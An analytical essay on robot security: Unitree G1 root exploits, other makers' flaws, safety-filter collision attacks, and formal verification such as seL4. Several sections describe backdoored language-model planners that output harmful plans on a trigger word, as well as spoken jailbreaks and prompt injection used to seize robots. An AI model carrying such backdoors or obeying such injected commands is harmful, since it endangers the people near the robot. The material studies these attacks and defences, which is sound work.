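On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, two separate ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a separately sold version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots and that they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have them.

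One attack works over a local network. The robot's chatbot service lets users upload documents for the chatbot to use, but hardly checks the names of the uploaded files. An attacker can choose a file name that puts a program into a folder from which another service runs programs as root. According to Paganini, the attack takes five messages and requires no login.

The other attack starts over Bluetooth and has more steps:

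1. An unpaired device asks the robot for an encrypted package containing the robot's own key. The robot supplies it to anyone in range, which would be safe if only Unitree's servers could open it and did so only for the owner.
2. The attacker sends the package to Unitree's cloud from a free account. The cloud opened it for any customer who had logged in, without checking whose robot it came from.
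3. With the key, the attacker can pass the robot's Bluetooth login and change its Wi-Fi settings.
4. An overlong Wi-Fi password triggers a backup routine that copies the text into a settings file without filtering it. The attacker can use this to make the robot join his own wireless network.
5. The Bluetooth program reserves 500 bytes of memory for incoming text but doesn't enforce the limit. The excess text overwrites neighbouring memory and makes the program run the attacker's command as root. To find the right place in memory, Laflamme used information he had obtained through the chatbot flaw.

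Unitree had evidently learned something from UniPwn. An attacker now needed a key specific to the robot, and only the company's servers could open the package containing it. But the missing check in the cloud removed that protection. The imaginary home robot's video server had the same flaw. UniPwn and the later attack, almost a year apart, also both involved unfiltered text in the Wi-Fi settings.

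Laflamme used two G1s in one room to show that a hijacked robot can pass the attack on to another. The test can't show how far an infection would travel. A worm keeps growing only if each hijacked robot infects more than one other on average. A G1 alone in a university laboratory has no other robot in range to infect, but one of thirty in a warehouse might reach most of the others.

Official severity scores do not reflect this spread. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack 7.7 out of 10, classing it as highly complex and as having no effect on any system beyond the robot itself. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the simpler network attack 8.7. A warehouse manager with thirty robots might reasonably worry more about the Bluetooth attack, despite its lower score.

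### How Unitree responded the second time

Unitree handled UniBLEed much better than UniPwn. Laflamme discovered the cloud flaw in May 2026, and Unitree added an ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, according to his timeline, which Paganini quotes. Unitree made the change on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install. Paganini reports that Laflamme called working with the company close to ideal.

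The check stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but it didn't remove the flaws in the robot. The Hacker News explains that an attacker could still use an account linked to the target robot, or a key he already had. A former student whose account still controls a laboratory's G1 could do this, as could anybody who collected keys before July. The check should also make a worm less likely, because a hijacked robot can no longer get the key to a stranger's robot from the cloud. It may help less if a company registers thirty robots to one account and an attacker gets into that account.

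Repairing the robots themselves took longer. The Hacker News could not identify a fixed version on 28 August. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether owners could get them. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme has not tested it himself.

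The sources also differ on his reward. The timeline that Paganini quotes lists $5,000 on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported a total of $6,700, and a later payment may explain the difference. Either sum is small for about three months' work on a $20,000 robot. DJI paid one researcher $30,000 after flaws were discovered in the Romo vacuum, although SlashGear reports that the company didn't specify which discovery the payment was for.

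### Whether Unitree is unusually careless

Two serious attacks in a year make Unitree look careless, but the researchers who criticised it most harshly also called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. The evidence that Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors give for this in their G1 paper is thin. A table lists the robot as having no "hardcoded" secrets, but the abstract reports a key that Unitree built into every unit. The paper also gives no data for the "industry average" in the next column. Still, the researchers sell protection for robots and had no obvious reason to flatter this one, so their praise suggests that other robots they had tested were worse.

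For a broader comparison, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They listed 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, and built a grid showing which defences work against which attacks. They then scored three humanoids (SoftBank's Pepper, Agility Robotics' Digit and Unitree's G1 EDU), giving more weight to the more serious risks. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

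A difference of almost 40 points suggests that makers vary a great deal. But the scores measure how well a robot's defences cover a list of known attacks, and don't come from trying to break in. A robot could have defences against most of those attacks and still be taken over through a setup program that doesn't check a password field. The researchers tested their scoring with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether the results depend heavily on particular numbers, but not whether high-scoring robots are harder to hack.

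The study of the mower, exoskeleton and window cleaner gives more direct evidence about other makers because it tested attacks on actual products. It reported 38 vulnerabilities and rated 30 of them critical or high in severity. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves and confirmed two of the exoskeleton's twelve flaws only by reading its code. Even allowing generously for these limitations, all three products had basic failures in checking who was sending commands.

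Five more cases involve different makers and mostly different researchers. Modern Robotics & A.I. covers the Shark vacuum and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* describes Yarbo's response to Makris. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* covers PolyScope 5, the operating system for Universal Robots' factory arms.

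| Product | Main weakness | What the attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo yard robots | One root password for every robot, which updates restored if the owner changed it | Access to any one robot | Some repairs to the app; firmware flaws unpatched in May 2026 |
| DJI Romo vacuums | Servers did not properly restrict who could reach which robot | A home-made remote-control app | Updates fixed the main problem, but some concerns remained |
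| Shark vacuums | One vacuum's digital certificate could command others | A certificate from a vacuum in the same cloud region | Cloud fix on 20 July 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Control page with no login | A connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | None reported |
| Universal Robots arms | Unfiltered text could become a system command | Access to a control service on the factory network | Fixed in PolyScope version 5.25.1 |

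Universal Robots made much the same programming error that Unitree made in UniPwn. Its software passed outside text to the operating system without filtering it. But Universal Robots handled the flaw differently. A researcher at the security company Claroty reported it through official American channels, and Universal Robots had a patch ready for customers. The company says it doesn't design its robots to be reachable directly from the internet. An attacker would usually have to get into the factory's network first, although one infected office computer might be enough if the factory hasn't separated its networks.

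At the other extreme, when Makris reported that he could control Yarbo's robots remotely, the company told him that the access was a deliberate feature for diagnosing faults. He then went to a journalist at The Verge, who visited owners and confirmed that the addresses and Wi-Fi details Makris had obtained were genuine. Yarbo waited until the story was published to promise better control of remote sessions and a centre to receive security reports. The company knew about the access, having built it, but apparently did not regard it as a vulnerability.

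The Vision 60 advisory concerns a missing login. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it. Two related flaws let an attacker join a live session unnoticed or shut out the real operator. A family with a robot vacuum might accept the risk of someone parking outside to reach its wireless network, but an army has to expect an enemy to try this, so the missing login is a larger security gap in a military robot than in a household one.

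Unitree is therefore one of many companies whose robots have such flaws. Nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, but engineers have long known how to prevent most of these flaws by giving each machine its own key, checking who owns it, filtering text and signing updates. These measures cost money and take time, but they require no new discovery. It's therefore more accurate to say that companies ship connected robots without taking known security measures than that they ship them before anyone knows how to secure them.

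### What the database of robot flaws contains

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 recorded weaknesses that the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

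The 79.1% figure covers every kind of record in the database, including software that runs on servers, which is naturally open to attack over a network. Only 255 of the records concern robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of those (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. This figure is more useful to a robot owner, and it fits the individual cases, in which logins and ownership checks are repeatedly missing.

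The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. The difference may overstate how far behind robot makers are on repairs, because they may have fixed some flaws without anyone confirming it. Programmers often develop AI software in public, where anyone can see a repair, while a robot maker may change its own servers or release firmware without explaining what it contains. Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, for example, is hard to classify as a fix because even the person who found the flaws hasn't tested it.

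The figure could also overstate how well protected owners are, because a confirmed fix is one the maker has produced, and customers may not have installed it.

### What counts of disclosed flaws leave out

A vulnerability record counts once whether it affects five prototypes or a million vacuums. Tokay0 observed about 674,000 Shark serial numbers that returned the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He tested the attack on only two vacuums, both of which he had bought, so this doesn't show that all 674,000 were vulnerable or that he controlled them. But one flaw in Shark's cloud could plausibly have exposed more homes than many of the other recorded robot vulnerabilities combined.

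Records also divide flaws differently. The UniBLEed attacks have only two official numbers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Bluetooth record alone covers "multiple chained vulnerabilities", and the network record combines three weaknesses. The study of consumer robots, by contrast, listed 38 separate flaws in three products. The twelve flaws it listed for the exoskeleton therefore cannot be compared directly with the G1's two records.

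The number of recorded flaws depends even more on which robots researchers choose to examine. Suppose twenty people test one maker's robot and find ten flaws, while nobody tests a rival's. The first maker has ten records and the second has none, even if the second robot is less secure. Unitree's robots are cheap enough for independent researchers to buy, and the company pays rewards for reported flaws, so its long list of published flaws partly reflects how much attention it gets. A yearly rise in records could mean that robots are getting less secure, that more people are looking, or both.

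Some of the people who count and publish these flaws have something to sell. Mayoral-Vilches promotes the AI tools of his company, Alias Robotics, in both papers he led. The security company VicOne helped build the new database, and Claroty sells protection for industrial systems. These interests are more reason to doubt the severity ratings and proposed remedies than to doubt that the flaws exist, since makers repaired several of the flaws and journalists checked some of the Yarbo findings in person.

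The investigations are also not all independent, because Makris or Laflamme took part in six of them: UniPwn, the G1 assessment, the Yarbo research, the Go2 flaws, the study of three consumer robots, and UniBLEed. If they tend to choose robots that look easy to break, their results would make the industry seem less secure than it is. However, researchers with no connection to them found similar missing checks in products from DJI, Shark and Ghost Robotics.

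None of these counts measures how often criminals attack robots. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had publicly documented a major cyberattack on a humanoid. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and TechRadar found no reports of attackers exploiting the flaw in Universal Robots' arms. Criminals may see little profit in robots while there are so many office computers to attack. But an owner might not notice an intruder who only watched through a camera. Yarbo did not promise to start logging what remote users do until Makris had published his findings.

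## How a hacked robot can cause physical harm

An intruder who controls a robot's motors can injure people, not just watch them through its camera. Robot makers have long worked to prevent injuries, but mostly accidental ones. Functional safety assumes that parts fail by chance and mostly independently of one another, but an attacker can choose which parts fail and when.

### Choosing the worst combination

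Suppose a factory arm can badly injure someone only if three things happen at once: a software fault makes the arm swing too fast, a worker is within reach, and the scanner that should detect the worker is broken. The fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, a worker is within reach 5% of the time, and the scanner is broken 0.1% of the time. If these events are independent, the arm will badly injure someone about once in 200 million hours, which a safety engineer might well accept.

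An attacker who controls the arm's computer doesn't have to wait that long, because he can watch the camera until a worker comes within reach, then falsify the scanner's reading and swing the arm. Safety engineers allow for some failures with a common cause, such as a power cut that disables two sensors together. They can estimate how often the power fails, but they have no comparable figure for how often someone will attack.

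Universal Robots sells robot arms that work beside people. A flaw in the arms' operating system scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could give an attacker complete control of an arm's controller, according to TechRadar. Whether the attacker could also make the arm hit someone harder than its safety settings allow depends on where those settings are enforced.

### From a command to a movement

When someone asks a robot to fetch a cup, the request passes through several layers of software and hardware. A planner, which may be a language model, breaks the request into steps such as finding the cup and grasping it. A controller works out how each joint must move. A safety filter checks those movements and changes any that would bring the robot too close to a person or an object. The motor drives then supply current to the joints. An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine.

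| Layer | What an attacker with root access to the main computer can do |
|---|---|
| Planner | Replace the steps with his own |
| Controller | Send his own movements to the joints |
| Safety filter | Switch it off, if it runs on the same computer |
| Motor drives | Nothing beyond their built-in limits on speed and force, unless the main computer can rewrite those limits |
| Emergency stop | Nothing, if the button cuts the power directly; ignore it, if the button only sends a message to the main computer |

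A hacker who takes control of a robot can also remove limits that exist only in its software. In their talk at the CCC congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao said they had altered Unitree's programs to unlock movements that the company had blocked on consumer models such as the G1 AIR.

Even a properly wired emergency stop works only if someone is free to press it. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes an accident at Tesla's Texas factory in which a robot pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Someone had forgotten to switch the robot off, and another worker had to press the stop button, which an engineer working alone might not have reached.

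Car makers faced the risk of attackers moving from one connected system to another before most robot makers did. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who had agreed to the test, was driving it. From miles away, they reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile phone network. They had worked out how to rewrite the software on one of its chips so that it could send commands over the car's internal network. They cut the transmission on a highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed, and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

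A music player does not need to control the brakes, so this was a failure of least privilege as much as a programming error. Within days, Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and said it knew of no injuries from the flaw. The researchers had warned the company months earlier, but only their public demonstration prompted the recall.

### When the safety filter works and the robot still collides

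*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker may be able to make a humanoid robot collide with something without breaking into its computer. The study examined safety filters that come with a mathematical guarantee.

Such a filter calculates a safety index, φ, from the distance to an obstacle and often the speed of approach. An index of zero or less counts as safe. Suppose the controller asks for a movement *u*ref when φ is above zero. One common type of filter chooses the movement *u* that solves this problem:

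minimise ‖*u* − *u*ref‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ −η

The filter changes the requested movement as little as possible while keeping it within the motors' limits and making the index fall at a rate of at least η, called the escape rate. If such a movement exists, the filter will find one. But this only guarantees that the index will fall, which doesn't always prevent a collision.

In a simplified example, an arm is moving towards a cabinet at one metre per second, and its filter slows it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. If the filter engages when the cabinet is 8 centimetres away, the arm brakes as required but still hits the cabinet at about 0.45 metres per second. The maker could require braking of 8 metres per second every second, which would stop the arm in just over 6 centimetres. But if the motors can manage only 6 in the arm's current posture, no available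 movement meets the requirement. Some filters then relax the requirement so that they can select a movement, which removes some of the protection.

An attacker can exploit this by giving the robot an extra errand. In Bao and colleagues' example, a hospital robot is bringing medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The errand is harmless and the robot completes it. But when the robot returns to its original task, it is in a posture from which the filter can't prevent a collision, or it picks up too much speed. Without the errand, the original task would have succeeded.

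The attacker in this study needs to know the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's current task, and the robot has to accept new tasks before finishing old ones. He can't run programs on the robot, falsify its sensor readings or change the filter. The researchers suggest that he could learn the settings by buying the same model and reverse-engineering its software. That is plausible for a robot anyone can buy, but the exact layout of a busy ward is harder to learn.

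The researchers tested seven filters on a simulated humanoid with one obstacle nearby, and found a successful attack on each. They could choose both the obstacle's position and the robot's task, which made the attacks easier than they would be in a room the attacker could not rearrange. The robot may also have come close to hitting the obstacle without any attack, since the paper lists clearances of 0.02 to 0.27 centimetres for the original tasks, if its units are correct.

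They then picked one attack at random for each filter and repeated it on a real Unitree G1, using only the upper body and a stationary obstacle. Each time, the real robot failed in the same way as the simulated one. This is good evidence that the attacks don't only work in simulation, but it doesn't show that they would work on a walking robot among moving people. The researchers avoided testing that, partly because a collision could ruin a $50,000 machine.

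Adjusting the filter did not reliably help. In one simulated attack, a higher escape rate prevented the collision, but the robot failed again when the researchers raised the rate further. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow, and the available movements could no longer satisfy the filter. The safe settings lay in a narrow range that varies with the task and the obstacle.

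The researchers also wrote a program called SIREN to search for harmful errands. With 125 simulated attempts per scenario, 65.5% of its errands succeeded, compared with 35.2% of errands chosen at random. That is 1.86 times the random rate, although the figure in the paper's abstract is three times. The text also counts 35 scenarios, but the results table has 40, which fits the percentages. The researchers had selected scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable, so the random success rate is less alarming than it would otherwise be. Some of the successes may have been robots getting stuck rather than colliding with something. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often an ordinary task is open to such an attack.

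One defence is to stop users from adding errands to tasks the robot has already scheduled, though this makes the robot less convenient to use. An emergency stop is of limited use because a humanoid that suddenly loses power may fall on someone. The researchers think the lasting remedy is a filter that predicts whether the robot will still have a safe movement available several steps later, but nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee this.

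### The test with the artificial hand

The same month, news reports described a hacked robot attacking an artificial hand with a knife. The test comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a study at Binghamton University in New York that is separate from the safety-filter study. It used a single arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presented the test as a warning about humanoids, although the robot wasn't a humanoid.

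The attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Many robots use a general language model on a central server, adapted to a kitchen or warehouse with a small add-on module. Without changing the main model, the attacker supplies the module, or the data used to train it, so that the module produces a harmful plan whenever an instruction contains a certain nonsense word. In the demonstration, when this word was added to a request to serve an apple, the plan was normal until the robot picked up the knife, and the last step was to cut the hand.

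The researchers tested this attack on seven language models. With the trigger, the models produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without it, they avoided harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time. In a household simulator, plans from five of the attacked models completed ordinary tasks in 44.5% to 70.7% of attempts on average, slightly more often than plans from the same models without the backdoor. An owner who tested the robot on ordinary requests would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. The researchers measured the trigger's success by the plans the models wrote, not by a robot's movements. All seven models were openly available and had at most about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger commercial models might behave differently.

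The attacker also needs a way into the supply chain, and someone has to say the trigger word. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this route realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one trained by an outside specialist, according to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes another backdoor that wouldn't need a spoken trigger. In that case, the attacker is a company that provides a robot's language-model controller as an online service, and the trigger is a sequence of the robot's own past actions.

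The Binghamton group has also designed a defence. In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), another language model checks each planned step before the robot takes it. The system keeps a record of what has already happened, because steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful plan. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmful if the robot has just put somebody's medicine in it.

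The researchers inserted harmful actions into household plans and tested six judge models on them. Three of the models found more of the harmful plans when they checked each step than when they read the whole plan at once. For the other three, step-by-step checking mainly added false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were false rose from about 7% to 31%, and the judge still missed about one harmful plan in twenty. In a real home almost every plan is harmless, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false, and a family might soon turn the judge off.

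Shiqi Zhang, another of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. That seems fair for accidents and simple attacks. But the defence depends on the judge being trustworthy, and it gives no protection if the attacker controls the computer that receives the judge's decision.

### Misleading a robot by voice or by sight

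Other attacks don't require a poisoned module or root access. A robot that takes orders through a language model shares the model's tendency to follow instructions from the wrong person. *BadRobot* used spoken jailbreaks in otherwise ordinary conversation to make such robots break their safety rules.

A successful jailbreak can make a robot move immediately, whereas a chatbot only produces text that somebody still has to act on. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words directly into movements. According to Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), researchers have adapted methods for jailbreaking chatbots to take full control of such models.

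The CCC speakers' attack went in the other direction, using prompt injection, an attack through language, to gain root access and complete a conventional takeover. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes a similar demonstration at a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025. After a single spoken command, a G1 walked up to a mannequin and struck it on the head, and the attack then spread to other robots nearby. If the account is right, the language model was the weakest part of the machine. But an investor's summary of press coverage is weak evidence, and this one omits how hard the blow was.

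A camera gives an attacker another way to reach the model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, describes backdoors that a visible object can activate. In one, when an image model recognises the object, it passes altered written instructions to the rest of the robot. A sign with a written command could work without a backdoor, but the robot's owner might also read it.

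A motor drive that limits the robot arm's force protects people whether a stranger shouted an order, a supplier planted a trigger or a thief stole a password, while better training of the language model helps against only some of these attacks.

### The record of injuries

There appears to be no confirmed case of a malicious hacker injuring someone through a robot. The incidents on a list Infobae published in November 2026 are accidents or have no known cause. In one, a Unitree G1 performing a dance in China turned unexpectedly and hit a child in the face.

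The closest case to an injury from hacking was a staged test. In May 2026 Makris, who was in Germany, drove a Yarbo mower at Verge reporter Sean Hollister, who was lying on the ground in the United States. Landymore's headline, *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, suggests a crime, but Kaspersky explains that the two men arranged the experiment together. Kaspersky writes that the mower ran Hollister over, but according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), it "nearly" did. Either way, the test showed that someone on another continent could drive a heavy machine at a person.

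Malicious hackers have taken over home robots as well. Activant Capital reports that strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, used them to chase pets, and shouted obscenities through the speakers until the owners unplugged the machines. A vacuum can't do much damage to an adult, but these intruders don't seem to have wanted money, and they might have behaved just as badly with a more powerful robot.

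The absence of confirmed injuries from hacked robots is evidence that the danger has so far been small. This evidence is weaker than it would be for cars, because investigators may not look for an intruder when a robot hits someone, and a careful attacker would want the attack to look like an unexplained malfunction. One of Infobae's cases is a video of a humanoid robot flailing at workers, and nobody has identified the model or the cause.

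### Whether the danger grows with the fleet

Sceptics can argue that injuries will stay rare because attackers have to be nearby, there are few capable robots, and criminals prefer money. The first reason is the weakest. UniPwn required Bluetooth range, but Makris controlled the mower from Germany, and the CCC speakers said they could take over any G1 connected to the internet. Owners can still reduce the risk. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, a robotics expert at the Swiss university explains why he considers its G1 secure despite the published flaws.

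A better argument is that criminals are interested in money. In 2025 hackers twice broke into the Russian robot maker Promobot, according to CNews. They cut the company off from its design documents and customer records, but CNews doesn't mention any attack on its robots. The motive isn't known, so this is only one suggestive case. A gang could also make money from physical danger, by making a hospital's robots unsafe and demanding payment to stop. The hospital might pay before anybody was hurt. People with a grudge and hostile states have other motives.

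The fleets are small, but estimates of their size conflict. According to heise online's *39C3*, the CCC speakers put sales of Unitree's G1 alone at more than 50,000. Half a year later, Activant Capital cited reports of about 37,000 Unitree robots of all kinds, so at least one figure must be wrong. Vacuums are the most common home robots and the least able to hurt anyone.

But a larger fleet increases the danger from attacks more than the danger from accidents. A million home robots running day and night, each with the factory arm's risk of one injury in 200 million hours, would injure about 44 people a year. The accidents would be scattered, and the maker could investigate the first few and correct the fault. If a flaw in the maker's cloud let an attacker command the whole fleet, and 5% of the robots had someone within reach, the attacker could threaten 50,000 people at once. With a fleet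 of 37,000 robots, the number would be 1,850.

These are upper limits, since some robots would be switched off or running different software, but shared design makes them more realistic. Recorded Future (2026) warns that robots' dependence on cloud services and central control makes the compromise of entire fleets more likely. Similarly, the Jeep recall covered 1.4 million vehicles because one flaw in a shared component affected them all.

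The number of people an attacker could injure would depend on what the robots can do once the attacker controls their main computers. A manufacturer can limit these injuries by fitting weaker motors, or drives whose speed limits software cannot change, before it sells the first robot. Adding them to a million robots already in people's homes would require a recall.

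## What "unhackable" can mean, and what a proof delivers

A system can be "unhackable" in three senses. In the absolute sense, no attack exists. In the modelled sense, no attack exists as long as the attacker and the machine behave as a written model describes. In the economic sense, attacks exist, but they cost more than they are worth to the attacker. A pocket calculator, a mathematically verified operating-system kernel and a bank vault illustrate the three senses, in that order.

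| | Absolute | Modelled | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed calculator with no radio | No. Someone could open the case and swap the chip | Yes, if the attacker can only press keys and the chip matches its design | Usually, because few people profit from a wrong sum |
| Verified kernel | No. An attack on the hardware could defeat it | Yes, if every assumption of the proof is true | Depends on what the kernel protects |
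| Bank vault | No. A crew with enough time can cut through the door | Yes, for a limited time against a crew with specified tools | Yes, if the police arrive first or the job costs more than the contents |

Even the calculator can't practically be checked by trying every calculation. With eight-digit numbers and four operations, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible calculations, and a tester who tried a million a second would need almost 1,300 years. Only a proof that covers all of them at once can show that the calculator is always right.

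The economic sense of "unhackable" suits vaults better than software, because a burglar has to cut through each vault separately, while a hacker can copy an exploit at no cost. Spending $200,000 on an exploit isn't worthwhile for attacking a single $20,000 robot, but if the same exploit works on 100,000 identical robots, it costs $2 per robot.

### How the seL4 proof works

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory. An attacker who hijacks it can usually reach everything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel written at NICTA, an Australian research institute. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues there published a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires.

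Such a proof is easier to explain for a simpler device, such as an electronic door lock with a four-digit code. The lock's specification is a mathematical statement that it may open only when the entered code equals the stored one. Its implementation is the program on the chip, which keeps four digits in memory and compares them one at a time. The proof must show that the program *refines* the specification, meaning that the specification permits everything the program can do. If C is the set of the program's possible behaviours and A is the set of permitted ones, the claim is that C ⊆ A.

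Nobody can list all the behaviours, so the proof works one step at a time. The engineers define a relation that matches states of the program with states of the specification, and prove that the starting states match. They then prove that if program state *c* matches specification state *a*, and the program moves from *c* to *c*′, the specification permits a move from *a* to some state *a*′ that matches *c*′. By induction, the program never does anything the specification forbids, however long it runs and whatever input it receives.

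The seL4 team built its proof in two stages, showing first that a detailed design matched an abstract specification and then that the C code matched the design. A program called Isabelle checked the roughly 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, including building tools, while writing the kernel had taken about two. During the work, the team found 144 defects in C code that was already running. The proof rules out classes of flaw such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory.

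The result depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, which turns C into machine code, makes no mistakes. (Later work removed this assumption for some processors by checking the machine code itself.)
- The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe.
- The start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code, which the proof didn't cover, are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
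- The specification describes what the owner actually wants.

The last assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose the lock's specification allows it to display any four digits after a wrong guess. A program that displays the stored code satisfies this specification. So proving C ⊆ A is not enough to show that a system keeps secrets. The seL4 team had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification before it could prove confidentiality in 2013.

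A kernel proof also doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel. The Bluetooth program that the UniBLEed attack exploited in Unitree's G1 would have had the same memory flaw on seL4. The kernel could have stopped a hijacked Bluetooth program from controlling the motors, but only if the designers hadn't given it access to them.

### The quadcopter that a red team could not take over

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to extend such methods to whole vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its red team began by taking over an ordinary quadcopter. Other teams then rebuilt the software, partly in programming languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that the new system was memory-safe, ignored malformed messages, ignored messages that failed authentication, and passed every good message its radio received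 on to the motor controller.

The red team then had six weeks and the complete source code, and found no security flaws. Few real attackers get such access. But the four properties don't cover a jammed radio, a false GPS signal or an intruder on the operator's laptop. The intruder's messages would pass authentication.

In a later test, Boeing's unmanned helicopter, Little Bird, ran seL4 on one of its computers, with the camera software in a separate compartment. The red team started with root access to that compartment. It could crash the camera software, but it couldn't break out and interfere with the flight controls. This result is more useful to makers of robots and AI agents than the earlier one, because it shows that a vehicle can keep flying safely after an attacker has taken over an unverified part. The engineers had also kept much of the helicopter's existing software, so companies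 may not have to rewrite everything to get similar protection.

### Why a failed attack cannot show that a system is secure

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that no observation can establish that a system is secure. Even if every recorded attack has failed, the next one might work, and one successful attack is enough to show that the system is insecure.

Testing a random sample of attacks gives limited assurance of security. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed, since at a 1% success rate the chance of 300 failures would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). But attackers don't choose at random; they search for the rare attack that works.

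Herley also concluded that the security field has no systematic way to decide which precautions matter most, because new attacks can add to the list of recommended precautions but nothing can remove one. Suppose an expert claims that no robot is secure unless its owner changes the password every month. To refute this, someone would have to show that a robot is secure without monthly changes, and no observation can establish that any robot is secure.

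His argument is strongest against claims of absolute security. Claims that a precaution is worth the trouble are easier to test. If 10,000 households stop changing their passwords every month and suffer no more break-ins than their neighbours, the precaution probably isn't worth it. A proof also avoids the problem within its model, where it covers attacks that nobody has tried. But the same asymmetry applies to whether a real machine fits the model, because an experiment can show that an assumption is false but can't show that all of them are true.

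### The case that unhackable systems are possible

The optimistic case starts from the fact that every vulnerability exists because somebody made a mistake or relied on a false assumption, so engineers can in principle remove them all. The program seL4 has come close. So has RockSalt, from 2012, a verified checker for a system that confines untrusted programs inside a web browser.

Engineers can also remove features and inputs that an attacker could use. If he controls nothing that a machine processes, he can't hack it remotely. A designer could store a controller's program in memory that nobody can rewrite, leave out browsers and user accounts, and have separate hardware discard every message that isn't short, correctly formed and authenticated.

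Hardware attacks seem less threatening on such a machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program stored there. But the attacker generally has to run code on the machine without interruption, know which memory chips it uses, and find out where to aim. A controller that never runs outside code gives the attacker no way to do this. Having three separate computers vote on every decision adds protection, because the attacker would have to flip matching bits in two of them at once.

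The same approach can limit what an attacker can do after taking over a complicated machine. Suppose a robot's main computer can reach the door lock only through a small chip that can send only "open" or "close". A hijacker can't use that link to attack the lock's software, but can still send "open", which may be all a burglar wants. Attackers often don't need full control. For example, someone can steal a company's customer list by compromising the database without compromising the kernel underneath it.

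Sceptics object that attackers can go around whatever engineers have proved. A proof about the kernel does not protect against a password in an unprotected file, an overly generous permission or an obliging employee. Security practitioners report that a skilled team with enough time and few restrictions still gets into almost any large organisation, often in one of these ways.

Large programs are also hard to verify. Some automatic checkers can handle a system with 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, but even 42 bytes of memory have more states than that. Larger programs need either a simplified model, which may leave out the flaw, or a proof that takes people great effort to construct. The seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel. A company that delayed a whole product for that much work would probably lose its market to a rival, and each update could require new proofs.

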